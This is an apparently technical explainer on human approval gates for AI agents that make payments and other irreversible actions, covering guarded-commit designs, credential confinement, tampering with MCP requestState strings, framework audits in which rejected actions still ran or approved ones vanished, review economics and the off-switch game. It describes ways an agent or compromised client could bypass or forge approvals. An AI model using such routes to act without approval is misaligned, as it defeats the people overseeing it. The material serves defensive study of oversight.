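An idempotency key solves this if the bank supports it. The key is an identifier sent with the payment, and the bank carries out only one payment per key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive it from the hash of the approval record, so every retry under one approval has the same key. If the first attempt succeeded, the bank recognises a retry as a repeat and doesn't pay again.

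The software in *Beyond Approved Actions* is more cautious and never resends a payment automatically once it has used the approval. If the outcome is unclear, it records that and blocks the steps that depend on the payment, such as marking the invoice as settled. Any new attempt needs a new approval. This is the better rule when the bank doesn't support idempotency keys, although the supplier may have to wait while someone finds out what happened. When the bank does support them, requiring a new approval adds delay and another prompt for little benefit.

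These measures don't cover a retry by the agent itself. If the agent sees an error and writes a new payment call, the company's software creates a new request. The reviewer's second approval produces a new record and therefore a new key, so the bank treats the payment as separate. The new request should show the reviewer that an earlier payment for the same invoice has an unknown outcome.

A company may also want to reuse an earlier decision so that reviewers don't answer the same question repeatedly. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this only if the policy version is the same, the current situation matches the earlier one in every detail that matters, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. The software then writes a new record with a pointer to the original decision. It can't base one reused decision on another. If the match fails, the question goes to a person.

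Reusing an earlier approval when an identical request comes back works well for something like a code change. It can be dangerous for payments, because an identical request may be a duplicate invoice. The "trust" option in Strands Agents is much looser, since it matches only the tool's name.

### The guarded-commit contract

The accounts agent might reach the payment tool by several routes. Suppose a clerk can approve payments to established suppliers but only the treasurer can approve payments to new ones. The verifier then needs a record of which route led to this payment, and an approval log with only a name and a time doesn't include that.

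Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by making approval part of the workflow's own records. Their main example is a coding agent that wants to merge its changes into a shared program, but the design fits any irreversible action. A program called an adapter performs the action, and it does so only if four conditions hold:

1. The workflow passed through the approval required for the route it took. A clerk's approval doesn't count if the payment came through the new-supplier route. The language model never reports the route, because it could report the wrong one.
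2. The decision used the same policy version and the same set of earlier records that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The action about to run is the one the reviewer approved, or the exact result of the reviewer's edit.
4. If the decision came from reuse or from an automatic rule, that reuse or rule met its own conditions. A reused decision also needs its new record.

If the approval is missing or invalid, the adapter blocks the action and the system can ask for a new review.

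Fixing the policy at the start makes it easier to reconstruct a decision later, but if the company discovers a fraud and tightens its rules while the $4,800 payment is waiting, the new rules won't apply to that payment. *Faramesh* evaluates the action again after approval, which seems better for payments because the ones already waiting may be part of the fraud. The four conditions also don't include the account balance. The design assumes one decision-maker for each approval, so a company that needs two signatures would have to extend it.

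The contract depends on credential confinement. Before agents, the person who approved a change on the code-hosting site GitHub usually also held the login that carried it out, so nobody could easily separate the two. With an agent, the agent's process may hold the login while a person reviews the change somewhere else. The agent can then act without the approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this, which a payment system could use as follows:

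- The system issues a short-lived key for one transaction and one exact payment, and only the adapter receives it.
- The network blocks the agent from the bank's servers, and a separate program forwards payments after checking the approval.
- The operating system hides the bank key from the agent's tools and offers them a single function for requesting a payment.

When the key is confined, an attacker who controls the agent can stop payments but can't forge an approval or pay without one. An attacker who controls the adapter or the approval records can still forge approvals and make payments without them. Many current products don't confine credentials this tightly. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials.

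Schrock ranks deployments by where the check happens. In the strongest kind, the bank verifies the approval before it pays. In the next strongest, the company's own software checks between the agent and the payment key. This protects well against agent errors and prompt injection, but anyone who controls the company's code can bypass it. In the weakest kind, the system only produces evidence and blocks nothing. Schrock requires each receipt to include the kind of deployment that produced it, so that a company can't present record-keeping as enforcement.

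### When the approval's state passes through the client

Before July 2026, an MCP server that needed a confirmation sent a question to the user's application, called the client, and kept the original tool call open until the answer came. Companies often run many copies of a server, and the answer had to get back to the copy that had asked. The July revision, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained in its release announcement, changes the procedure:

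1. The client calls a tool, for example one that deletes three files.
2. The server returns a question instead of a result. It also returns a string called `requestState`, which can record how far the work has got.
3. The client puts the question to the user.
4. The client calls the tool again with the original arguments, the user's answer and the same string. Any copy of the server can now finish the job.

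This makes approval practical for more services. In the announcement, the database company Supabase says that asking for approval had been hard to support because its server keeps no record between requests. Its tools can now ask before they create a project that costs money or run a query that deletes data.

The client holds the string while the user decides, and the client may be faulty or under an attacker's control. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate, the question is "Delete 3 files?" and the string is in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. It decodes to `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes how an attacker could change step 1 to step 2 in a string like this and replace the three files with a system file. The server would then resume after the confirmation step,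 as if the user had agreed, and delete the system file, which the user was never asked about.

The final specification, in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), tells servers to treat the string a client returns as though an attacker had written it. If the string can affect what the server allows, the server must protect its integrity. For example, the server can attach a code that it computes from the string and a secret key. A client without the key can't produce a matching code for an altered string, so the server rejects the altered string.

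An unaltered string can still cause harm if it is used in the wrong context. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that servers put the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request inside the protected string. Because the client sends the arguments again, without the fingerprint it could show the user a $4,800 payment and then send the user's approval back with a $48,000 one. These measures don't prevent a client from reusing the string before it expires. A server that makes payments therefore has to keep its own record of used strings, even though the revision was meant to spare servers from keeping such records.

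According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the official Python software encrypts the string by default and gives the user ten minutes for each question. It also ties each answer to the exact question, so the server asks again if the wording changes. A question that includes a live exchange rate can therefore change on every attempt, and the server then keeps asking until the client stops, by default after ten rounds. Developers who use the software's lower-level interface have to turn the protection on themselves.

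Even if the server's string is protected, a compromised client can return it unchanged with an "accept" that no user gave. An uncompromised client may not involve a person either, because the Model Context Protocol's Python reference allows a client that is an agent to generate the response automatically. For the $4,800 payment, the company would want the approver's own signature, as in Schrock's draft, or a separate confirmation server, as in *CHEQ*.

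A question can also change while the reviewer is thinking. Suppose the accounts agent asks which of two bank accounts to pay, and the reviewer chooses the second. Meanwhile, the agent has found another account and put it second in the list. *Research-Native by Construction* prevents this mix-up by computing a hash from the decision's identifier, the kind of question and the identifiers of the choices. When an answer comes back, the software computes the hash again and rejects the answer if the two hashes don't match. The decision keeps its identifier when the choices change, so the log shows that both questions concerned the same decision.

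This hash doesn't cover the wording of the question or the facts shown with it. If the choices are always "approve" and "reject" and the decision keeps its identifier, the payment amount could change from $4,800 to $48,000 without changing the hash, so a payment also needs a hash of the action itself.

### What the verifier can't check

An approval can pass every check even if the approver never read the request. If the approver's phone asks for a fingerprint or PIN, the signature shows that someone who could unlock the phone approved what the phone was asked to sign. The company could make approval take more effort. Strands Agents, for instance, lets developers require the approver to type "confirm", but people can type a word without looking at the account number. If the approver had to type the last four digits of the account number, the company would know the approver had looked at them,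 but not whether the approver had compared them with the supplier's record.

Understanding is harder still to verify. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their contract can show that a decision was valid under the policy, but not that it was correct. A reviewer may read every field of the payment without knowing that the supplier went out of business last month, or may know and approve it anyway because they don't care.

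A reviewer who phones the supplier to confirm the account number and one who taps "approve" in the middle of another conversation can send the verifier equally valid responses. Schrock suggests looking for indirect signs of careful review across many approvals, such as how quickly people sign and how often they refuse. An approval signed one second after the request appeared is good evidence that nobody read the request, but a ten-minute delay may only mean that the approver was away. The company can also run drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the screen and the action don't match.

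## Tests of whether software obeys the decision

Engineers can test many of these checks without a human reviewer. A script answers "approve" or "reject", and the engineers look at what the software does next. Deng and colleagues ran an audit of this kind in November 2026, using three language models, several agent frameworks and 100 public n8n workflows.

The audit checks software for two properties. Refusal safety means that a rejected action never runs after the decision, even if the action is later undone. Authorization completeness means that approved work is completed within a set number of steps, as long as the approval still stands, the action is still possible and any conditions on it still hold. The remaining work at any moment is P = A − D, where A is the set of actions that the latest decision authorizes and D is the set already completed. A reviewer who withdraws an approval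 removes that action from A.

Testing only whether software blocks rejected actions, or only whether it completes approved ones, would reward useless software. When Deng and colleagues ran a program that refused everything, it prevented all 100 rejected actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. A program that carried out everything did the reverse.

Each test is a pair of runs that start from the same business state, with the same customer, order and proposed action, but one run receives Approve and the other receives Reject. A Reject run alone would not be enough, because the action might fail to run for an unrelated reason, such as a broken tool. If the action runs after Approve but not after Reject, the decision made the difference. Deng and colleagues checked the database rather than the agent's own account, so an agent that wrote "I've cancelled your order" got no credit unless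 the order was cancelled. When an approved action had not run, they ran it on a copy of the data to confirm that it had been possible.

### Models obey refusals and sometimes ask twice

The model tests took place in a simulated online shop, where the agent cancels orders, arranges exchanges and changes addresses. GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each completed 100 pairs of runs, with one approval and one rejection in each pair. No model carried out a rejected action in the 300 rejection runs. In the 300 approval runs, GPT-6.1-Sol left four approved actions unfinished and Claude Haiku 5.5 left three.

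In most of those seven, the model asked the customer another question. For example, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one of two approved orders and then asked again about the other. It also confused a customer's profile address with the address on an order. One of its extra questions was reasonable, because an exchange turned out to involve a price difference and the model asked the customer to confirm it. Deng and colleagues still count that case as unfinished, but they distinguish it from plain omissions.

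In another 72 rejection runs, the conversation included pressure to proceed, such as an urgent shipping deadline or an earlier, broader approval. The models carried out none of the rejected actions and completed the other work they were allowed to do.

These results are encouraging, but nothing outside the model would have blocked a rejected call in this part of the audit. The finding of zero failures therefore measures how well a model follows an instruction. It is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3.7% for each model on tasks like these, which would be high for an agent that handles payments.

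Of a larger set of 3,300 approval runs, 68 (about 2%) were unfinished. The prompt also varied across these runs. When it included a ledger of what the person had approved and what was already done, all three models finished 150 of 150 runs. When it restated the exact approved action, GPT-6.1-Sol finished 150 of 150, up from 142 on the same tasks, but Claude Haiku 5.5 finished only 144. On matched tasks, none of the differences between prompts was statistically significant. A ledger is still worth adding because it takes little effort, and a harness that kept its own could detect unfinished work without relying on the model.

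### Approved work that disappears in the harness

To test the harness separately, Deng and colleagues held the proposed calls and the decisions fixed and watched whether the approved calls ran.

The largest loss was in CrewAI, an open-source framework, which failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions in the audit. It held back the action in all 672 rejection runs. A CrewAI workflow can run a step, show a person the output and use the person's feedback to choose the next step. According to CrewAI's documentation, a language model can interpret free-form feedback and reduce it to an outcome such as "approved" or "rejected", which brings back the problem of a model deciding what the reviewer meant. The failures in the audit, however, occurred after the software had correctly recorded the approval.

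The missing actions came from workflows that had paused at a join or a router. A join waits for several parallel branches to finish, and a router chooses which branch runs next. Suppose one branch checks an invoice while another waits for approval of the payment, and the join needs both. After the pause, CrewAI still had the approval and the finished branch's result, but it had lost the record that the join was waiting, so it never scheduled the approved step. When Deng and colleagues fixed this in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran.

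The researchers built the runs by repeating 42 proposed actions under different arrangements. The 50% figure therefore depends heavily on which arrangements they included, and it isn't an estimate of how often CrewAI users lose approved work.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) skipped an approved action in a narrower situation. In three test tasks, the agent proposed two cancellations at once and the person approved both. ADK cancelled both orders when the approvals arrived one after the other or as separate parallel replies, but only one when the application combined them into a single reply. The failure occurred in all three tasks with all three models. An accounts department could have the same problem if its approval screen had an "approve selected" button that sent the approvals for two payments in one reply.

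When the researchers replayed saved proposals through two other frameworks, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, both completed all the comparable runs, so pausing an agent doesn't necessarily cause the losses.

### Two transfers with outdated approvals

Deng and colleagues tested another framework, Agno, with simulated banking tools. It had the more dangerous problem of carrying out transfers that nobody wanted anymore.

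In one test, a person approved a transfer on the condition that the account kept a certain reserve. To see the problem in numbers, suppose the treasurer approves the $4,800 payment as long as at least $10,000 stays in the account:

1. The account holds $16,000 when the treasurer approves, so the payment would leave $11,200.
2. Before the agent resumes, another authorized payment of $3,000 settles, and the balance falls to $13,000.
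3. The agent resumes and makes the $4,800 payment. The account now holds $8,200, and the treasurer's condition has failed.

Agno made the transfer in all four runs of this type with each model. Comparing fingerprints would not have prevented it, because the amount and the account were exactly the ones the person had approved. The last of the eight checks described earlier would have stopped it, because that check retests the conditions for paying immediately before the payment. The software has to store the reserve as a rule it can evaluate, because a verifier cannot check a condition that exists only in the conversation.

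In the other test, a person approved one transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer in a new message. Agno resumed with the old confirmation still attached and carried out the old transfer before it processed the message. This also happened in all four runs with each model. Checking that the approval still matched a live request would have prevented this, but only if the withdrawal cancelled the stored approval and the harness processed any new instruction before releasing a held action.

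Agno handled newly approved work less consistently. After the withdrawal, the replacement transfer was missing in two runs with GPT-6.1-Sol, eight with DeepSeek and none with Claude. When the agent handed its remaining work to a specialist agent, the counts were zero with GPT-6.1-Sol, one with DeepSeek and seven with Claude. These counts aren't a fair comparison between models because Deng and colleagues had to adapt the procedure to get two of them to the approval step.

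A Stop button creates a similar timing problem. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a failure in which the user stops the agent but a request stays on the screen, and a late click on "Allow" still runs the step. It suggests pressing Stop at each phase of a run and repeating the open-request case thirty times, since a timing fault may appear only occasionally. The test orders events by sequence number because two events can occur in the same millisecond.

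### Reject buttons in public workflows

The n8n test used workflows that people had already published. Deng and colleagues started with 5,606 of them, of which 267 had a built-in step for waiting, and selected 100 with approval paths they could interpret. Of these, 33 didn't complete both paired runs. The researchers removed two more that failed the check that Approve led to the action, and another six because the two runs weren't comparable. Reject stopped the action in 55 of the remaining 59 workflows, and the action still ran in the other four.

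Three of the four waited for a person to respond but did not check the response. They sent a customer reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post regardless of which button the person clicked. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status field to "Approved". Changing that value to "Pending" fixed the error.

All four workflows passed an automated check for an approval step, so a company that audits its workflows by looking for approval steps would have missed the faults. Clicking Reject once in a test copy of each workflow would have revealed them.

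### Actions that run while the reviewer is deciding

Suppose the accounts agent asks to make the $4,800 payment and, in the same step, emails the supplier to say that the money is on its way. The payment waits for approval, but the email may already have gone. Khan (2026) tested for this in July in *Stop Means Stop*. Five of the six frameworks in the study could pause for approval before an action, and in all five, an action running alongside the approval request went ahead during the pause. The five included LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Both had done well in the replays by Deng and colleagues, which tested whether the proposed action followed the decision rather than what else ran in the meantime.

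Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the gate, but on a different branch, ran before any decision. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own path ran before a decision. The parallel actions finished before the software could accept an answer, so a faster reviewer would not have helped.

Khan tested whether real models trigger the fault by running four of them through LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tended to produce parallel calls. An action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, from none of 300 with DeepSeek to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, an older model. In this setup, however, the approval request was on one branch and the consequential action on another. A company that puts each consequential action behind its own gate avoids most of the danger. On customer-service tasks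 that Khan hadn't written, models usually looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

LangGraph's documentation also warns that a paused step reruns from its beginning after the answer arrives, so an email sent before the approval request in that step goes out twice. To prevent the early actions, Khan makes every action pass through a separate program. With it, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. That result holds only if the agent has no other route to the bank or the mail server.

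### Replaying 271,035 recorded decisions

To evaluate their guarded-commit design, Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested its validator, which checks whether every route to an action passes through the right approval gate. They generated 999 artificial workflow plans, some sound and some with a planted fault: a missing gate, the wrong type of gate, or a gate that covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is good evidence that the algorithm works as intended, but the plans contained no loops, and the test didn't include attempts to get around the gate with a stolen credential.

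They then converted 271,035 public records of human decisions into the design's format. The software rebuilt the reviewed item with the correct fingerprint in all 252,386 records that included one. The records also let the researchers ask how often an earlier decision, or an automatic rule, would have given the same answer as the person:

| Recorded decisions | Records | Reviews skipped by reusing decisions | Disagreement with the person | Reviews skipped with rules added | Disagreement with the person |
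|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine translations for Wikipedia | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Suggestions from a writing assistant | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | No rule | No rule |

The disagreement figures are shares of all decisions, including those that still went to a person. The figure for writing suggestions is probably high because the software treated two cases as the same if the preceding text and the prompt matched. It did not compare the suggestions themselves, so one "accept" could carry over to a different suggestion.

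For translations, the added rule skipped review of short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed checks on vocabulary and structure. It removed another 8.2% of reviews but added 5.2 percentage points of disagreement, so people had changed about 63% of the passages it would have let through. A keyword search found that many of the edits smoothed awkward phrasing or reordered words, which the rule's checks didn't cover. The search could label only 14% of the disagreements, and some edits were probably matters of taste, so 63% isn't an error rate, but it is still far too high for a rule that publishes text without review.

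Bindschaedler and colleagues say their records were useful because they showed which rule was behind the added disagreement. This was easy in the translation test, which had only one rule. A company with fifty overlapping rules would need the records much more, but the study doesn't show how well they would work there. The study also made no comparison with a live approval system, and the public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority.

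### What the failure counts mean

If the same action runs after both Approve and Reject from the same starting point, the software has a fault. An engineer can reproduce the fault and confirm the repair. Deng and colleagues also compare the decision, the model's call, the harness's attempt to run it and the final change in the data. The earliest mismatch shows which part needs fixing. For instance, if the model never wrote the approved call, repairing the harness won't help.

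These tests don't show how often such faults affect real users, because Deng and colleagues chose shopping cases that seemed likely to cause trouble and n8n workflows with readable approval paths. Four of the 59 workflows failed, or 6.8%, with a statistical range of roughly 3% to 16% that doesn't correct for how they were picked. The count also doesn't show how many people used the four faulty workflows or how often those people clicked Reject. Scripts supplied every decision in the audit, so a workflow could pass every test and still pay a forged invoice that a tired reviewer had approved.

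The results also apply only to the versions tested, which were CrewAI 1.15.37, ADK 2.14.0, Agno 3.1.12 and n8n 2.43.5, and frameworks change quickly. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) list the tested version on 7 November and a release on 12 November that keeps the outputs of earlier steps when a workflow resumes after human feedback. That change probably fixes a different problem, because the finished branch's result was still available in the failing runs. No release note up to 24 November mentions the lost joins or routers. A company that uses parallel branches in CrewAI should therefore approve a few harmless actions in a test copy after each upgrade and check that they run.

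## What a gate is worth when reviewers miss things and take time

A gate costs money even when its software works perfectly, because someone has to read each request, payments wait for review, and the reviewer sometimes refuses a payment that was fine. The gate is worth having only if the reviewer stops enough bad payments to make up for that cost.

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful and L the loss if a harmful action runs. The reviewer's catch rate is d and the wrongful refusal rate is f. Each wrongful refusal causes a loss of B, and each request adds a loss of c from review time and delay.

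Without a gate, the expected loss per action is p·L. With one, a harmful action runs only if the reviewer misses it, so the loss falls to p·(1 − d)·L and the company saves p·d·L. In return it pays c every time, plus B whenever the reviewer refuses a legitimate action. The gate pays when

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·B + c

For the accounts agent's $4,800 payment, suppose that 1 payment in 1,000 is harmful and that the company would lose the whole amount. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of good payments and that each wrong refusal costs $20 to sort out. Volunteers who used the approval screen designed by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision, or about $0.55 of reviewer time at $60 an hour.

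- Cost per payment: 0.999 × 0.05 × $20 + $0.55 ≈ $1.55
- Saving at d = 0.136: 0.001 × 0.136 × $4,800 ≈ $0.65
- Saving at d = 0.6: 0.001 × 0.6 × $4,800 = $2.88

The lower catch rate comes from Anthropic's study of paid testers. At that rate the company loses about $0.90 on every payment it reviews, while at a catch rate of 60% it gains $1.33. The gate breaks even when the reviewer catches about 32% of harmful payments.

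The size of the loss matters as much as the reviewer's skill. With everything else unchanged, the net value of reviewing one payment is:

| Loss if a harmful payment runs | Catch rate 0.136 | Catch rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $480 | −$1.48 | −$1.26 |
| $4,800 | −$0.90 | +$1.33 |
| $48,000 | +$4.98 | +$27.25 |

L is the loss that remains after recovery. If the bank could get back 90% of stolen money, the $4,800 payment would belong in the top row, and neither reviewer would be worth paying. If nobody can reverse the payment, L is the full amount. A loss that would bankrupt the company should count for more than it does in the formula, because a closed company can't make up the loss through small savings on thousands of later payments.

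A screen that helps reviewers catch more harmful requests can also make them refuse more legitimate ones and take longer. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of harmful requests and 8% of legitimate ones, in a median of 16.3 seconds. With the researchers' screen, they refused 76% and 14%, and took twice as long. At $4,800, the two screens are worth almost the same, $0.22 and $0.26 per payment, but at $48,000 they are worth about $20 and $33. Half the requests in the study were harmful, and people tend to miss more when bad cases are rare, so both screens would probably do worse in an accounts department.

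### How much an approval lowers the risk

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 payments and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.136 refuses one or two of the harmful payments. They also refuse about 500 legitimate payments and approve about 9,490. About 1 in 1,100 approved payments is therefore harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 before review.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any rates:

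P(harmful | approved) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

At d = 0.6, the risk falls to about 1 in 2,400. If d equals f, the risk is p. For example, a reviewer who refused 13.6% of all requests at random would have the same catch rate as Anthropic's testers, but that reviewer's approval would provide no evidence.

This matters when other people rely on the approval. If the bank skips its own fraud check because the company has already approved the payment, it may be replacing a good check with a poor one.

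Most refusals are mistakes too. At d = 0.136, about 1 refused payment in 370 is harmful, and at d = 0.6, about 1 in 84. Colleagues who complain about a refused payment will nearly always be right, which may make the reviewer more reluctant to refuse the next payment.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose one reviewer can handle 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds. The simplest model in queueing theory, M/M/1, gives an estimate of how long each request waits. In this model, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times follow an exponential distribution, and a single reviewer takes requests in order. The queue can grow without limit, and nobody withdraws a request. If λ requests arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

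| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Requests in the system | Share taking over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes | 5 | 0.7% |
| 110 | 92% | 6 minutes | 11 | 8% |
| 115 | 96% | 12 minutes | 23 | 29% |

At 120 requests an hour the queue has no stable length and keeps growing, although the reviewer is working as fast as before.

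Real waits can be longer than the M/M/1 model predicts, because agents often send requests in bursts and some reviews take much longer than others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general model in which the wait before review begins is proportional to (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its average. In M/M/1, v = 1. If most payments take seconds to review but a few require a phone call to the supplier, v might be 3, and the wait would double even if the average review time stayed the same.

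Timeouts turn some of this delay into refusals. With the 15-minute expiry in Schrock's sample request, up to 29% of requests would expire if 115 arrived each hour. The share would be somewhat lower in practice, because a reviewer who skips expired requests gets through the queue sooner. If each blocked payment costs $20, expiries alone could add more than $5 to the average cost of a payment, and the gate would then cost more than it saves even at d = 0.6. Agents that resubmit expired requests would lengthen the queue. Letting payments run on timeout would avoid those refusals but lower a catch rate of 0.6 to about 0.43.

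The easiest way to shorten the queue is to review each request faster. At 115 requests an hour, cutting the average review from 30 seconds to 25 cuts the average time to a decision from 12 minutes to about 2, which will appeal to a manager who watches only the queue. But if reviewers save those five seconds by not comparing account numbers, the catch rate falls, and every drop of 10 percentage points costs $0.48 per $4,800 payment.

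Bartolucci and Vivo show that it can be rational to skimp on checking when there is a queue. In their model, each extra minute of checking removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk but delays everyone else. The reviewer should check an item only if its chance of being wrong exceeds θ/(κK), where κ is the rate at which checking removes risk, K is the loss from a missed error, and θ is the loss from using a minute of the reviewer's time, including the delay to others.

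For the $4,800 payment, if κ = 1 per minute, a minute of checking removes about 63% of the risk. When a minute costs $1, the best checking time is about 94 seconds, which catches 79% of harmful payments. If a longer queue raises the cost to $2.40, the best time falls to 42 seconds, which catches 50%. Above $4.80 a minute, the reviewer should approve without looking. Risky items take longer to check, so a run of them can lengthen the queue and raise the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, making risky items more common raised the threshold from an 11% chance of error to 33%.

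*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar threshold on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial statements. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained errors. In 96% of reviews the model checked either every line or none, and with a known error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. People may be less consistent, but a reviewer who has correctly learned that almost every payment is fine has the same reason not to check.

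*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer. Above it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. For instance, splitting 115 requests an hour between two reviewers would cut the average time to a decision from 12 minutes to about one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues for capping review work because an uncapped queue hides overload by letting quality fall without anyone deciding that it should. With a cap, someone has to choose which requests wait.

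### Adding a second reviewer

The company could instead require two people to approve the same payment. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a harmful payment with probability (1 − d)², so the catch rate becomes 1 − (1 − d)², or about 0.25 for d = 0.136. If both reviewers miss exactly the same payments, the catch rate stays at 0.136. For example, if the approval screen hides the account number, both will miss a forged one.

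Adding a second reviewer may not be worth the money, even if the two work independently. At d = 0.6, a second reviewer raises the catch rate to 0.84, which saves $1.15 more per $4,800 payment. But the second reviewer also refuses some legitimate payments and takes time over each one, which costs about $1.47. The second reviewer breaks even at payments of about $6,100, so a rule requiring two approvers only for large payments makes sense.

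Real reviewers' mistakes usually overlap, but not completely. Anthropic showed the same 1,053 dangerous commands to its testers and to an automated reviewer, which missed 116. The testers would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, but they refused only 6. Some commands were evidently hard for both, so adding the testers raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

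Using a different kind of reviewer may reduce this overlap. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and had AI models look for them. One review by the model that produced the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model may simply have been the better reviewer.

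### The off-switch game

So far the company has been deciding whether to install a gate. In the off-switch game, the agent decides whether to use one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot and a human who both want the best outcome for the human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can do one of three things:

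- It acts immediately, and the result is worth U.
- It switches itself off, and the result is worth 0.
- It proposes the action and waits. If the human allows it, the result is worth U. If the human switches the robot off, the result is worth 0.

A rational human who knows U, the action's value to them, allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting for the human's decision therefore lets good actions through and blocks bad ones, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is very confident, because the game includes no penalty for asking the human.

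The accounts agent fits the same model. A legitimate payment is worth $20 to the company and a harmful one costs it $4,800. Compared with paying immediately, waiting for an imperfect reviewer gains

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B

This is the value formula without the cost of review. Waiting is worth $4.80 per payment with a perfect reviewer and $1.88 with a reviewer who has d = 0.6 and f = 0.05. With the same f and d = 0.136, it is worth −$0.35. In that last case, an agent that had these rates and was designed only to save the company money would not ask for approval, even if review were free.

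Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the gain when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which is steep if the human reliably separates good actions from bad. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The formula weighs what the robot can learn from the human's decision against what it would lose if those overrides were random.

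Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $100. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for approval gains about $8. If the human makes mistakes, mostly on close calls, and allows an action worth $100 only 73% of the time, waiting loses about $13 because the human blocks too many good actions. If the robot is much less sure, with a standard deviation of $300, waiting for the same error-prone human gains about $60.

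The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. This reasoning is sound for toddlers, but it is dangerous in an agent that overestimates its own judgment, because it would lead the agent to ignore a competent reviewer. Designers can make the agent less certain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. An enforced gate with credential confinement is safer, because the company then doesn't have to rely on the agent's assessment of its reviewers.

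The original game also has no penalty for asking and ends after one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust the agent or step in. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds separate penalties for asking and for checking, since a question interrupts the person even if they simply let the agent proceed.

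### Choosing when to ask

If the reviewer is perfect, an agent can follow the rule in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) and ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking)/(cost of an error). Asking costs the accounts agent $0.55 and an error costs $4,800, so it should ask about any payment with more than a 1 in 8,700 chance of being wrong. With an imperfect reviewer, f = 0.05 and B = $20, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,900 at d = 0.6 and 1 in 420 at d = 0.136. A payment with a 1 in 1,000 risk is therefore worth asking about if the reviewer is perfect or d = 0.6, but not if d = 0.136.

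The rule also depends on a realistic estimate of the agent's own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans and similar matters. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its information was 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, reached that point at 91%. Most models also overestimated their accuracy. Training one model to calculate the trade-off explicitly brought it almost exactly into line with the rule, but only when it was given the accuracy of its information. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

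On longer tasks, the agent also has to decide how many steps to complete between checks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, but checking every step takes nearly as long as doing the work.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates the schedule of checks that takes the least time. For each possible next check, the program adds the time for the check to the expected time for finding the first error, correcting it and redoing the steps after it. It works backward from the end of the task to find the best sequence. In one five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85–90% chance on the others. After step 1, the program places checks after steps 2, 3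 and 5, so the last two steps share a check.

In the study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

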